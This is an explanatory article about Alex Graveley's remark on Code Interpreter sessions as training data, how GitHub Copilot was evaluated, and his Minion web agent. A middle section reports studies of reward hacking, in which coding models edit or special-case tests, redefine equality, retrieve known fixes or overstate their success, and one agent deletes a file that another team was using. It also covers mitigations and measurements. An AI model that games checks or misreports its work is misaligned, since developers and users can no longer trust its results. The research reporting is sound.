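# Alex Graveley on Latent Space, GitHub Copilot and AI agents

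## What Graveley said on Latent Space and how it was received

Alex Graveley is a software engineer who was chief architect of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that GitHub built on OpenAI's models and that at first suggested code as the programmer typed. He later founded Minion AI, whose product did tasks in a web browser. Latent Space is a podcast "by and for AI Engineers", according to Apple Podcasts' *Latent Space* page. Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx, and Alessio Fanelli founded and host it. Fanelli is also a partner at the investment firm Decibel, according to AI Engineer's conference profile *Alessio Fanelli*. Graveley's one known appearance on the podcast lasted about half a minute, late in a two-hour group conversation published on 10 July 2023. The conversation was about Code Interpreter, then a new ChatGPT feature.

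CryptoSlate's summary of Graveley's career starts in 1997 with GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, and continues through the note-taking program Tomboy and several years at VMware. In 2011 he co-founded Hackpad, a shared-document editor that Dropbox later bought. He then worked at the bot-detection service hCaptcha and the payments project MobileCoin, and was at GitHub from April 2020 to December 2022. No Priors, which interviewed him in March 2023 for *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot?*, also credits him in its episode notes with creating Dropbox Paper. No Priors calls him Copilot's "chief architect", which CryptoSlate lists as his job title, while other interviewers call him its creator.

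A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose or code. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as working through a website to make a booking.

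### The Code Interpreter episode

Code Interpreter let ChatGPT write Python, run it in an isolated environment and read the result. OpenAI announced it in March 2023, gave some testers early access, and opened it to all paying users between 6 and 8 July. Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5* describes the environment as having no internet connection, accepting files of up to 100 megabytes and including more than 330 Python libraries.

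That weekend Alex Volkov, who ran a weekly live discussion of AI news, hosted a live audio conversation about the feature on Twitter Spaces. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger who had been using Code Interpreter almost daily for a couple of months, did most of the explaining. Many of the other participants had gained access only a day or so earlier.

Latent Space published the edited recording with a long essay by swyx, whose thesis gave the episode its title. He argued that Code Interpreter deserved to be called GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had released no model by that name. One reason was that the model behind it seemed to write better code than ordinary GPT-4. The other was that letting a model spend more time on a problem, by writing and running code, was a new way to make progress. Swyx took this second idea from Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing AI and found that a little search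 during play helped as much as making the precomputed strategy a thousand times bigger. That poker result is the source of the "1000x capabilities leap" in the post's subtitle. Nobody had benchmarked Code Interpreter, and in a footnote swyx asked any reader who could do so to get in touch.

The hosts counted more than 17,000 listeners, their largest audience until then. Willison (2023) repeated the figure with an "apparently" in *Latent Space*, a short post on his blog. The figure seems to be a running total of people who tuned in at some point, so it is a poor guide to how many were listening when Graveley spoke, about a hundred minutes into the published recording.

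### Graveley's half-minute

Graveley's remark responded to what the others had been saying and makes little sense without it. Five minutes earlier, somebody had asked Willison whether he told Code Interpreter to debug its code or it did so unprompted. "It just does it," Willison replied. The model wrote a program, ran it, and tried again if it got an error or a wrong result. He had watched it go five or six rounds without further prompting. Sometimes it gave up or kept trying the same fix, and then he coached it as he would an intern, suggesting for instance that it split the text into lines instead of using a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text).

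Al Chang, another participant, said this worked because of how language models use context. A model cannot back up in the middle of a line of thought, but once a failed attempt is in its context window, it can take account of the failure on the next try. After too many failures, though, the failed attempts filling the window could do harm, and it was best to start a new session.

Willison also said that when he had watched the model run its own code successfully, he could skip the cycle of running and fixing it himself.

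At 1:39:29 the moderator recognised "Alex", the creator of Copilot, and asked whether he had played with the tool yet. Graveley said he was "just here to listen", but that he had tried it a little and found it very promising. His one substantive point was that the process the more active users were describing was "like the most valuable training data in the entire world". Previously, he said, code from Codex (OpenAI's earlier code-writing model) or a similar model went to the user, and there was no way to tell whether it worked. With Code Interpreter, the model ran the code, criticised the result and regenerated the code, and the user might criticise it too. As a result, he said, "they're going to get way, way, way better at writing code".

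The published transcript garbles an important phrase in the middle of this. It reads "or whatever open, I didn't know if the code worked", as though Graveley were recalling his own experience as a programmer. He almost certainly said "OpenAI didn't know". The transcript mangles the company's name similarly elsewhere (once as "opening, I"), and his next clause is about how "they're getting signals from that". On the literal reading, he was repeating Willison's point that it is convenient to know that your code runs. More likely, he was talking about what the company that trains the model can learn from its customers' sessions, which nobody in the surrounding discussion had mentioned.

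Graveley pointed to two sources of information, the result of running the code and the user's corrections, and made a prediction that follows if OpenAI trains on them. He did not say that OpenAI was training on these sessions, or how it would. He gave no figures and no examples from his own work, and he did not mention Minion AI or anything he had learned from building Copilot. His claim that such sessions are the best training data available goes much further than his argument for it. Knowing whether code ran is obviously better than not knowing, but showing that these sessions are the best data would take evidence, which he had no time to offer.

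There is a small doubt about whether the speaker was Graveley. The transcript labels the passage "Multiple Speakers", as it does for most people on the call, and at least two other men named Alex took part: Volkov and Alex Reibman, who had spoken about evaluating agents some twenty minutes earlier. The section heading, "Alex Graveley joins", and the moderator's introduction of him as Copilot's creator are good enough grounds for the attribution. The recording was also edited. At 1:45 in the published timestamps, the moderator remarks that the group has been talking for two hours and four minutes, so about 19 minutes had been cut by then. The cuts could have included a longer exchange with Graveley, though nothing later in the recording refers to one.

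### The reception

The moderator said "Yeah, definitely" and called on the next people in the queue.

The first of them, Gabriel, had been testing the size of Code Interpreter's context window by pasting in texts of different lengths, which he had measured with OpenAI's token counter. He found that the tool rejected anything much above 8,000 tokens, and he put the window of ordinary GPT-4 in ChatGPT at 4,000. The moderator thanked him for "a great update", a warmer response than Graveley had received. The discussion then turned to whether OpenAI would let developers use the Code Interpreter model in their own programs.

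About eight minutes later, a speaker whom the transcript does not name came closest to taking up Graveley's idea, though without referring to him. The speaker suggested saving Code Interpreter's output to a file and using it to fine-tune an openly available model, such as Meta's Llama, to behave the same way. That does treat the sessions as training data, but the aim was to copy what OpenAI's model could already do, whereas Graveley had been talking about how that model would improve.

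The essay did not mention the remark either. Swyx named Graveley in the title as one of four guests, but quoted Willison from the conversation and not him. Swyx listed Graveley's company, Minion AI, among the agents that act directly on the user's live browser or desktop, where a mistake could be "catastrophic", and compared using them to riding in a self-driving car with your hands always on the wheel. He preferred to have a model's code run in a sandbox first, arguing that running code is the only way to know whether it does what you expect. Graveley had used a similar premise to predict better models, but swyx used it to argue for safer products.

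Willison's blog post about the episode names swyx, Volkov and Daniel Wilson as fellow speakers, but not Graveley. No reader comments or later articles about the remark are known. None of this means much. A moderator who is two hours in and still has a row of raised hands is not going to stop for a debate about training data, and Graveley had said at the outset that he had come to listen.

About nine minutes before Graveley spoke, there was real disagreement on the call. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, said as soon as he joined that he had not yet used Code Interpreter. He knew the problem, though, because Perplexity in its early days had used Codex to build a Twitter search tool that let people plot such things as the distribution of their followers. He expected the new feature to work well with GPT-4 but was "pretty skeptical" that it would add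 much for people who were already good programmers. As he began to say whom it would help instead, the moderator interrupted to point out that Willison knew how to code and had been doing things with it that he would not otherwise have done.

Willison answered that the tool made him more ambitious, and he gave two examples, the first of them trivial. He had wanted a nested table of contents for a tutorial, and Code Interpreter took 30 seconds to write about 15 lines of Python that produced it. Writing the code himself would have taken five or ten tedious minutes, so he might never have bothered. He noticed that the model made the same off-by-one errors he would have made, then fixed them.

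The second case was Symbex, a tool for finding specific functions and classes in Python code, which Willison had since released publicly. It relies on a Python module that turns code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program's parts. Willison did not know the module well and thought learning it would have taken him a full day, which he did not have the patience for, but GPT-4 had been trained on thousands of examples of its use.

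Willison's examples show that at least one very capable programmer got value from the tool. However, the times are his own estimates, and in both cases the gain came from work that he found boring or did not already know how to do. Someone who shared Srinivas's doubt could accept all this and still hold that the tool adds little when an expert is doing familiar work. The examples do undermine the assumption that experts spend most of their time on such work. Srinivas did not reply before the discussion moved on.

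His company's later history makes the doubt look dated. In February 2026, Perplexity released an agent called Computer, which Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, presented as a new direction for the firm. Jones (2026), in *Perplexity's 'Computer' wasn't always planned*, reports that Perplexity built it in two months, after spending six on its web browser, and takes the difference as a sign of how much easier AI has made building products. Jones adds that a browser and an agent are not directly comparable. Still, Perplexity's developers presumably know how to code.

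### Whether there is a longer interview

No full conversation between Graveley and the Latent Space hosts has been found, though guests with his background often get an hour or more on the podcast. The 2023 *Sitemap*, Latent Space's index of that year's posts, has his name in one title, that of the Code Interpreter episode. His name does not appear in any title in the 2024 *Sitemap*, or in the 2025 *Sitemap* entries up to mid-April and shortly after.

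Outside directories cover most of the time since. Metacast's *Latent Space* page shows an episode from early May 2025, and an AI-education site's page lists episodes from 23 May to 11 September. Web Directions lists 100 episodes between 6 January and 2 November 2026, including an interview with GitHub's Kyle Daigle about the company's plans for agents. Moon FM continues the list to 19 November. None of these pages names Graveley as a guest. However, they don't cover the autumn of 2025 or the last weeks before December 2026, and he could have spoken in a group conversation whose title doesn't name him.

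Graveley gave longer interviews on other shows. In March 2023, four months before the Code Interpreter episode, he talked on No Priors about how his team built Copilot. On 3 July 2024, he recorded Chroma's *Alex Graveley on Building Minion* (2024), in which he discussed fine-tuning and how to gather data for it from people and models.

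## Whether running code gives the best training data

Graveley argued that Code Interpreter let OpenAI learn whether its model's code worked, and that the model would improve as a result. OpenAI could already run its own tests, but it had no results for the code that customers asked for. Code Interpreter supplied those results because it ran the code on OpenAI's machines. The record of a session contains the request, perhaps some failed attempts with their error messages, any complaints from the user and, if the model succeeded, a version that worked.

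In his half-minute Graveley ran together three signals that can disagree: the code ran without an error, it passed a test, and the user was satisfied. Take this Python function for averaging a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) // len(numbers)
```

The double slash divides and then rounds down to a whole number. For the list 2, 4, 6 the function returns 4, which is correct. For 4, 5, 5, 4 it also returns 4, but the right answer is 4.5. Python reports no error either time, so anyone who judges code by whether it runs without errors will count this function as working. It also passes a test that uses only the first list. The user may not notice the mistake either, since an average product rating of 4 gives them little reason for doubt. Users can also reject correct code. Someone averaging four salaries, one of them very large, may complain about a correct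 mean because they wanted the median.

Execution feedback is what one learns about code by running it. It includes errors and test results but not the user's opinion. An ordinary Code Interpreter session has plenty of information about errors and some about the user's opinion, but seldom a proper test, because few people who upload a spreadsheet and ask for a chart also supply the correct answers. In the Latent Space conversation, Willison described something close to a test. He told the model what the solution should look like and gave it example data, but the model itself judged whether its output matched.

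### Two ways to train on the results

The simpler way is to let a model attempt many tasks, throw away the failures and fine-tune on the rest. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba built about 800,000 programming tasks that a computer could check. Some came from real changes to projects on GitHub. For others, the team planted bugs in working software and kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed once it was undone. A larger model then worked through such tasks, producing a trajectory, or full sequence of steps, for each attempt. The team removed the trajectories that ended in failure and trained on the rest. A successful trajectory can still include mistakes and their repair, which is much of what makes a Code Interpreter session interesting as training data.

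Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. The model attempts the same question several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, the push for each attempt depends on its "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

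Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question because the scores are the same. Other terms in the formula limit how much one update can change the model.

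*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A rule compared mathematical answers with the known ones, and for programming-contest problems the system ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

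The evidence about code is more mixed. R1-Zero reached the 80th percentile on the contest site Codeforces. The final model, R1, reached the 96th, but its training also included fine-tuning on examples, so the result can't be attributed to checked rewards alone. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, R1-Zero solved 43.2% and R1 49.2%. DeepSeek acknowledged that in software engineering R1 was not a huge improvement over its earlier V3 model. Testing a whole project took so long that the company had made little use of reinforcement learning for such tasks. The Qwen Team's 800,000 tasks, a year later, were aimed at this kind of work.

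DeepSeek's trial and error involved no customers. Its researchers concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. A company with those things can produce as many records of failure and repair as it can pay for, each with a proper test. This seriously weakens the claim that customers' sessions are the most valuable training data in the world, though it fits well with Graveley's reason for valuing them.

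### Whether OpenAI used the sessions

OpenAI says in general terms, in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026), that it trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations with it unless they opt out. It excludes business customers' data by default. On its help site, OpenAI adds that if a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, it may train on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out. OpenAI's later coding product, which reuses the name Codex, has a separate setting for training on "full environments".

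Neither version of the page mentions Code Interpreter, and OpenAI is not known to have said that it trained on those sessions. It may well have, since they were ChatGPT conversations like any others. OpenAI's models did become far better at writing code, as Graveley predicted, but nobody outside the company can tell how much these sessions contributed. The success of training with automatic checks therefore supports his general idea, but not his prediction about that data.

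The closest published test of the prediction comes from another company, in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team extracted training signals from what users of a coding agent wrote and did in response to its work. Scores improved on five internal benchmarks, with a gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private one. The team calls users the most faithful judges of an agent's work because they know what they wanted. A gain of that size suggests that such sessions are valuable for training, but it doesn't show that they are more valuable than tasks with tests, which the team also uses on a large scale.

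### Passing the test without doing the task

A test only approximates what the programmer wants, but training rewards whatever passes it. If the only test of the averaging function is the list 2, 4, 6, then a function that always returns 4 passes and is fully rewarded. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training reinforces cheating when it succeeds.

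*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the habit by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the correct count for one input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had cheated.

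GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which researchers had changed one expected answer, and 54% of those in which they had instead added a contradictory test beside the original. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer. Models sometimes edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

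Zhong and colleagues also varied whether a model could see its failures and try again, the loop that had impressed everyone on the Code Interpreter call. Averaged over the models, further attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

These tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rates are little guide to how often a model cheats when a task is possible. They were also measured on finished models, so they don't show that training on checks caused the behaviour. Evidence for that comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a training exercise with a check that a model can game. On a different set of programming problems, the reward-hacking rate of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 3% originally and 38% after reinforcement learning on the exercise. For another, Qwen3-8B, the rate was still 3% after fine-tuning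 on examples but rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Results from small models in a purpose-built exercise are weak evidence about the size of the effect in commercial training, but they show that reward hacking can spread beyond the task where a model learned it.

Agents also cheat on tests that can be solved honestly. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditing model classified 63% of the successes as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for actions outside the scope or rules of its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, at rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats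 its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the trajectories can miss violations.

The newest figures on how often agents cheat vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst result in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than gaming tests as cheating. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

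GPT-5's 76% and Astra's 0.8% come from tasks with little in common, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has almost gone away. The spread within Gray Swan's own results is more informative. Presumably all these developers train with checked rewards of some kind, so a very high rate of cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of the method.

### How far better checks help

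*The Verification Horizon* has the best evidence that developers can lower the rate during training. The Qwen Team built an automated judge to remove bad tasks, such as those whose instructions relied on a private Slack discussion or whose tests required the program to reproduce a typo. The team also monitored how the agent reached its answer, because testing the finished code can't show whether the agent looked up the original fix.

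With both in place, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have looked worse on the tests alone even though its rate of clean solutions rose by half.

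The team's analysis of the training runs shows why it had to watch the agent's behaviour. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests succeeded 47% of the time, compared with an average of 60%, perhaps because agents mostly tried this when they were already stuck. Attempts in which the agent retrieved material from the existing solution succeeded 72% of the time. Only about 4% of attempts were of this kind, but a reward based on tests alone would have encouraged more of them.

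Some precautions are much simpler. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though the models also did worse on normal tasks. Letting GPT-5 stop and flag a faulty task cut its cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

The Qwen Team does not think any fixed check will last. As a model improves, it finds weaknesses that a weaker model missed, so the developers have to keep improving the check. Rogero similarly thinks that harder tests reduce cheating, but that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks.

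Whether the user's reaction, the part of Graveley's data that no test can replace, is easier or harder to game is less clear. The Qwen Team considers it relatively robust, because users judge whether the work was useful to them. But a company can't ask customers to grade millions of training attempts, so it may train a second model to predict what people would like. DeepSeek avoided such models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited during large-scale training. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, it used rewards based on people's preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Users' reactions can also mislead, because someone who believes a false report that the code works will be satisfied at first. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that found agents in real coding sessions often overstated their success to users.

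## How Copilot was built and evaluated

GitHub also relied on tests and users' reactions when it built Copilot, mainly to choose between versions of the product rather than to train a model. Graveley gave his fullest account of this to Chroma in 2024, three or four years after the events. Several of his colleagues have described the same period, and they agree with him on most of the story but give different numbers.

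### A small team and an experimental model

Graveley says the chance to work with OpenAI came up in 2020 and nobody else at GitHub wanted it. Most people there thought AI applications either worked badly or did too little for anyone to pay for. "We had a tiny, tiny little team," he recalls. OpenAI sent a mid-sized model trained on the code it had on hand, thinking GitHub might find a use for it. He says Copilot shipped about 12 months later, presumably meaning the free technical preview of June 2021, since the paid version came out a year later.

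Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer, also remembers the doubts. GitHub's blog (2023) quotes him as saying that every six months or so someone would suggest general-purpose code generation, and the answer was always that it was too difficult. But the small team was in a much better position than Graveley's account suggests, because it had the support of Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time. Friedman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI's GPT-3 "really blew my mind" and that he wanted to build products with it before he knew what they would be.

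In Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke, Friedman's successor, said the original team had about three people. He added that this count was "cheating a little bit", because OpenAI and Microsoft had their own people working on the model and the computing behind it.

Interviewers call both Graveley and Oege de Moor Copilot's creator. De Moor, who joined GitHub when it bought his company, says in Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* that he founded the project. In its notes to the Dohmke interview, Sequoia Capital credits de Moor with the idea of using GPT-3 for code, and Graveley with the architecture and the name.

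### The blanked-function test

The team evaluated new models and prompts with what Graveley calls "probably the craziest eval you can imagine". It downloaded a random Python repository (a project's collection of files) from GitHub, chose a test that passed, and blanked out "the body". The model then wrote a new body, and the team reran the test to see whether it still passed.

Graveley doesn't make clear which body he means. He had just been talking about choosing a test, so he could mean that the model rewrote the test itself. Antoine Buteau understands him that way in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Graveley*, a list of points from Graveley's interviews and writing. But a pass would then mean very little, as a small example shows:

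```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split())

def test_initials():
    assert initials("Ada Lovelace") == "AL"
```

If the team deletes the last line, the model can write `assert True` in its place and pass without checking anything. Even a sensible new test will pass, because the function already works. If the team instead deletes the second line, the model has to write code that turns "Ada Lovelace" into "AL", and a test the project's own programmers wrote checks whether it works.

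Eddie Aftandilian, a researcher on GitHub's Copilot team, explained on the podcast SE Radio how the team tested Copilot. The team installed a public project's dependencies (the other software it needs) and ran its tests. If they passed, the team picked a function that the tests covered well, deleted its body, asked Copilot for a replacement and reran the tests. Coverage matters because if no test calls the function, the tests will pass whatever Copilot writes.

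Graveley recalls that the first model got functions right 6 to 8% of the time and the next version 15%. After many small jumps, the rate reached 60 or 70% near release. He says that when you are stuck at 15%, you feel as though the thing will never work, and you try random ideas.

The other figures don't fit such a steady climb. Dohmke recalls that by August 2020, about two months after the team first tried GPT-3, a fine-tuned version could solve 92% of a set of coding exercises that GitHub's engineers had submitted and fill in 52% of the Python functions taken from open-source projects. GitHub's *Technical Preview*, the web page for the June 2021 launch, gives 43% on the first try and 57% within ten tries.

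The launch figures deserve the most weight, because GitHub published them at the time and said how many tries they allowed. Graveley may have been remembering a later model or an easier set of functions, either of which could explain the gap. Dohmke's 52% may have allowed several tries. The figures are enough to show that the models improved a great deal, but not how quickly.

Graveley attributes the gains to better models from OpenAI and better prompts from GitHub, which did no fine-tuning at that stage. Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python at the top of a file meant for another language, so the team added a line to the prompt naming the correct language. About a month later, according to GitHub, it found that the file's path worked better. A name like "connectiondatabase.py" shows the language and also suggests that the code will need a database library. Later the team added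 similar passages from the programmer's other open files, which Aftandilian says produced quite a large improvement.

### Why several answers were worse than one

With the earliest model, the team would generate about ten versions of a function and run the test to see which was right. At a success rate of 7%, each try fails 93% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten works is

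1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

So a model whose individual answers are nearly always wrong can produce a right one about half the time if it gets about ten attempts. In the evaluation, the test picked out the right answer automatically. A programmer who is just starting to write a function usually has no test for it yet, and so has to read the candidates to find the right one.

Even 52% is optimistic, because some functions are much harder than others, and a model that has failed once on a function is likely to fail on it again. If the model could always write 7% of the functions and never the rest, ten tries would do no better than one. In GitHub's launch figures, the success rate was 43% for one try and 57% for ten, whereas ten independent tries would have succeeded 99.6% of the time.

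Friedman says the team tried showing users several answers. Users pressed a key, waited, and then had to read three versions of a block of code. Usually none was any good, or they couldn't tell which to pick. Friedman thinks the team did this partly to improve the model using people's choices. That is close to what Graveley later found so promising about Code Interpreter, but Copilot's users had to do extra work to supply the feedback and got little in return.

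Suppose a function takes two minutes to write and a candidate takes 15 seconds to read. At a 7% success rate, reading a candidate saves an average of 8.4 seconds of writing, which is less than the time spent reading it. Offering more candidates doesn't help, because each one loses time on average. With these numbers, reading saves time overall only when the success rate is above 12.5%. Making wrong suggestions quicker to dismiss would lower that threshold.

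### Grey text and delay

The team tried several interfaces before settling on Copilot's final one. It first built a chatbot for programming questions. Friedman says the demonstrations were fabulous, but roughly three in four answers were useless. The team then tried generating whole functions on request, which also disappointed. Next it tried short completions in a drop-down menu, which were better.

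Friedman credits "Alex" with the rule that combined the long and short suggestions. Copilot used the code's syntax tree to check whether the cursor was at the beginning of a block, such as the body of a function or loop. If so, it suggested the whole block. Otherwise, it suggested only the rest of the line. The suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor, as in Gmail, and the programmer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it.

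In Buteau's summary of the 2023 No Priors interview, Graveley makes a similar case for blocks. A developer could quickly judge whether a suggested block did what they intended, so it could be useful even though the model was often wrong. But according to Friedman's history, whole functions had already failed when users had to ask for them and compare several. The length of the suggestion therefore can't have made the difference.

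A speaker at an IT Revolution event said that a bad suggestion you asked for takes effort both to request and to reject, whereas with grey text you just keep typing. In the example above, if a glance takes two seconds instead of 15, the success rate needed to save time overall falls from 12.5% to under 2%.

Graveley's own explanation, in the Chroma interview, is more psychological. His team tried having people say what they wanted before the model generated it, and he concluded that people mostly don't think that far ahead but react to what is in front of them. He also points out that he can judge a piece of code much faster than he can search through everything he might write. That is also true of a list of options, though, and that interface still failed.

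Speed mattered as much as layout. According to Buteau, Graveley told No Priors that a suggestion was useless once the developer had typed past where it belonged, and that the team investigated network delays in different regions. Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit of GitHub's research group describe the same problem in Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next*. Early on, GitHub lacked the necessary chips in some regions, and users far from the United States accepted far fewer suggestions. The round trip across the Atlantic added a few hundred milliseconds, and by then people had kept typing and never saw the suggestion.

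One of the two guests thought the target for Copilot's response time was 100 milliseconds but warned against relying on that figure. At the 2023 AI Engineer summit, a speaker named Rodriguez said the Codex model behind Copilot had often answered faster than that. Because Copilot had to be fast, the team couldn't simply choose the model with the best test score. Friedman says the product came together when the team used a model small enough to be quick but big enough to be accurate.

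Finding this combination took four or five months of "tinkering". Friedman's evidence that it worked is that more than 60% of the GitHub engineers who installed Copilot were still using it 30 days later. They were not a random sample of programmers, but their continued use is informative because people switch off an unwanted tool that keeps putting text on the screen.

### What a pass leaves out

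GitHub took its test functions from public repositories, and OpenAI trained Codex on public code. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the original functions and passed the tests by reproducing them. Aftandilian says the team did not want an exact match with the original, because that would suggest memorisation. However, the procedure he describes counts all functions that pass the tests, including memorised ones.

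Recitation was rare in ordinary use. GitHub (2021) searched suggestions made to its own and Microsoft's developers for overlap with the training code, and an automatic filter flagged 473 cases. After GitHub set aside near-duplicates and cases that didn't amount to recitation, 41 remained, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot. This is only partly reassuring, because those developers were presumably writing mostly new code, whereas the blanked-function test put the model in the middle of an existing public file, where recitation was most likely.

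Memorization matters least when the team compares two prompts for the same model, since it should help both about equally. It matters more when the team compares two models, because the newer one may only have memorized more. It matters most for a figure like 43%, which readers will naturally take as the chance that Copilot can write a function they need.

De Moor later had this worry at XBOW, his company that automates security testing. Its system scored 75% on well-known hacking exercises, and he suspected the model was "simply regurgitating the answers". The company wrote 104 new challenges that no model could have trained on, and the system scored 85% on them. Unless the new challenges were easier, memorization does not explain the first result. Writing new tasks takes a lot of work, but it tests for memorization much better than arguing about what was in the training data.

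Even without memorisation, the blanked-function test is an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a post about Copilot and productivity, mentions suggestions that "weren't yet exactly what I wanted" but helped the programmer get started. The test scores these as failures. It can also pass insecure code, because ordinary tests often don't check for security flaws. SE Radio's host asked Aftandilian about *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study in which about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were insecure. He replied that the study deliberately used security-sensitive tasks, so the figure does not apply to all suggestions.

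One of GitHub's key measures of what programmers wanted was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. Ziegler and other GitHub researchers studied it in a 2022 paper, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. Users accepted more suggestions in the evenings and at weekends. Aftandilian guesses that people were then working on personal projects, which tend to be smaller and simpler. He also found that acceptance was above average for Haskell, though he didn't know why. Haskell is fairly uncommon, so one might expect Copilot to do badly in it.

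The acceptance rate therefore has the opposite weakness to the tests, because it can change while the quality of the code stays the same. The rate was lower for users across the Atlantic and higher on Saturdays, although the quality of Copilot's code had not changed. A product could also raise its rate by suggesting only short, obvious completions. GitHub partly allowed for that risk by also measuring how many characters users kept. It ran its live experiments for whole weeks so that a version tested over a weekend would not look better than it was.

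GitHub used the two measures in a sensible order. It started with the blanked-function test, an easy way to reject bad models and prompts, and then tried the remaining ones in experiments with real users. Graveley's score of 60 or 70% comes from the first stage. Friedman's retention figure is better evidence that GitHub had a product people would use.

### Coding tests since Copilot

One of Copilot's early tests used self-contained programming problems that the team had collected from colleagues. Ziegler says the first model solved about half of them. The rate soon rose above 90%, before Copilot had launched, and GitHub stopped using the problems because "the models just got too good".

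Filling in one function is now a small part of what developers test. SWE-bench and the Qwen Team's tasks still use a project's tests to check whether the code works, but the model must first find which part of the project to change. It usually works as an agent, with tools for reading files and running code. These tools have made contamination harder to control, because an agent may be able to look up the published fix. With Copilot's early models, the only risk was that they had memorized the function.

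## How Graveley's web agent worked and how his case for it has held up

After Copilot's general release, Graveley left GitHub to return to an older idea, a computer that could do a personal assistant's errands. In 2016 he had built software for human assistants who chatted with customers and used the web to manage their email, buy things and pay their bills. He was probably at Magic, Inc., where CryptoSlate lists him as an engineer from January of that year. A small model suggested each reply, and the assistant edited it or did something else. The suggestions helped inexperienced staff stay polite to rude customers, but Graveley told Chroma that he couldn't work out how to make the software act in the real world. By the time he started Minion, he thought the models were good enough.

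### Booking a hotel

When a user gives Minion a request such as "I want to book a hotel," the software takes snapshots of the current web page and the chat and sends them to a language model. The model picks one action, usually clicking something, filling in a field or replying to the user. The software carries out the action, then sends the model new snapshots so it can pick the next one.

In Graveley's example, the start page has a link for hotels, so the model clicks it and lands on Expedia. It finds fields for the place and date. The chat contains neither, so it prompts the user for both. Once it has the answers, it fills in the form, presents some options, checks everything and requests payment.

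Minion acted until it sent the user a message and then waited, so it never had to decide whether it had finished. If the user asked for a hotel and then a flight, the same loop continued with the whole hotel conversation still in the context window, which could confuse the model. As one remedy, Graveley suggests joining two unrelated tasks at random in the training data so that the model learns what to ignore. That works badly for a hotel and a flight, because information from one often matters to the other. For such tasks, he wanted people to carry out the combined task and record what they did.

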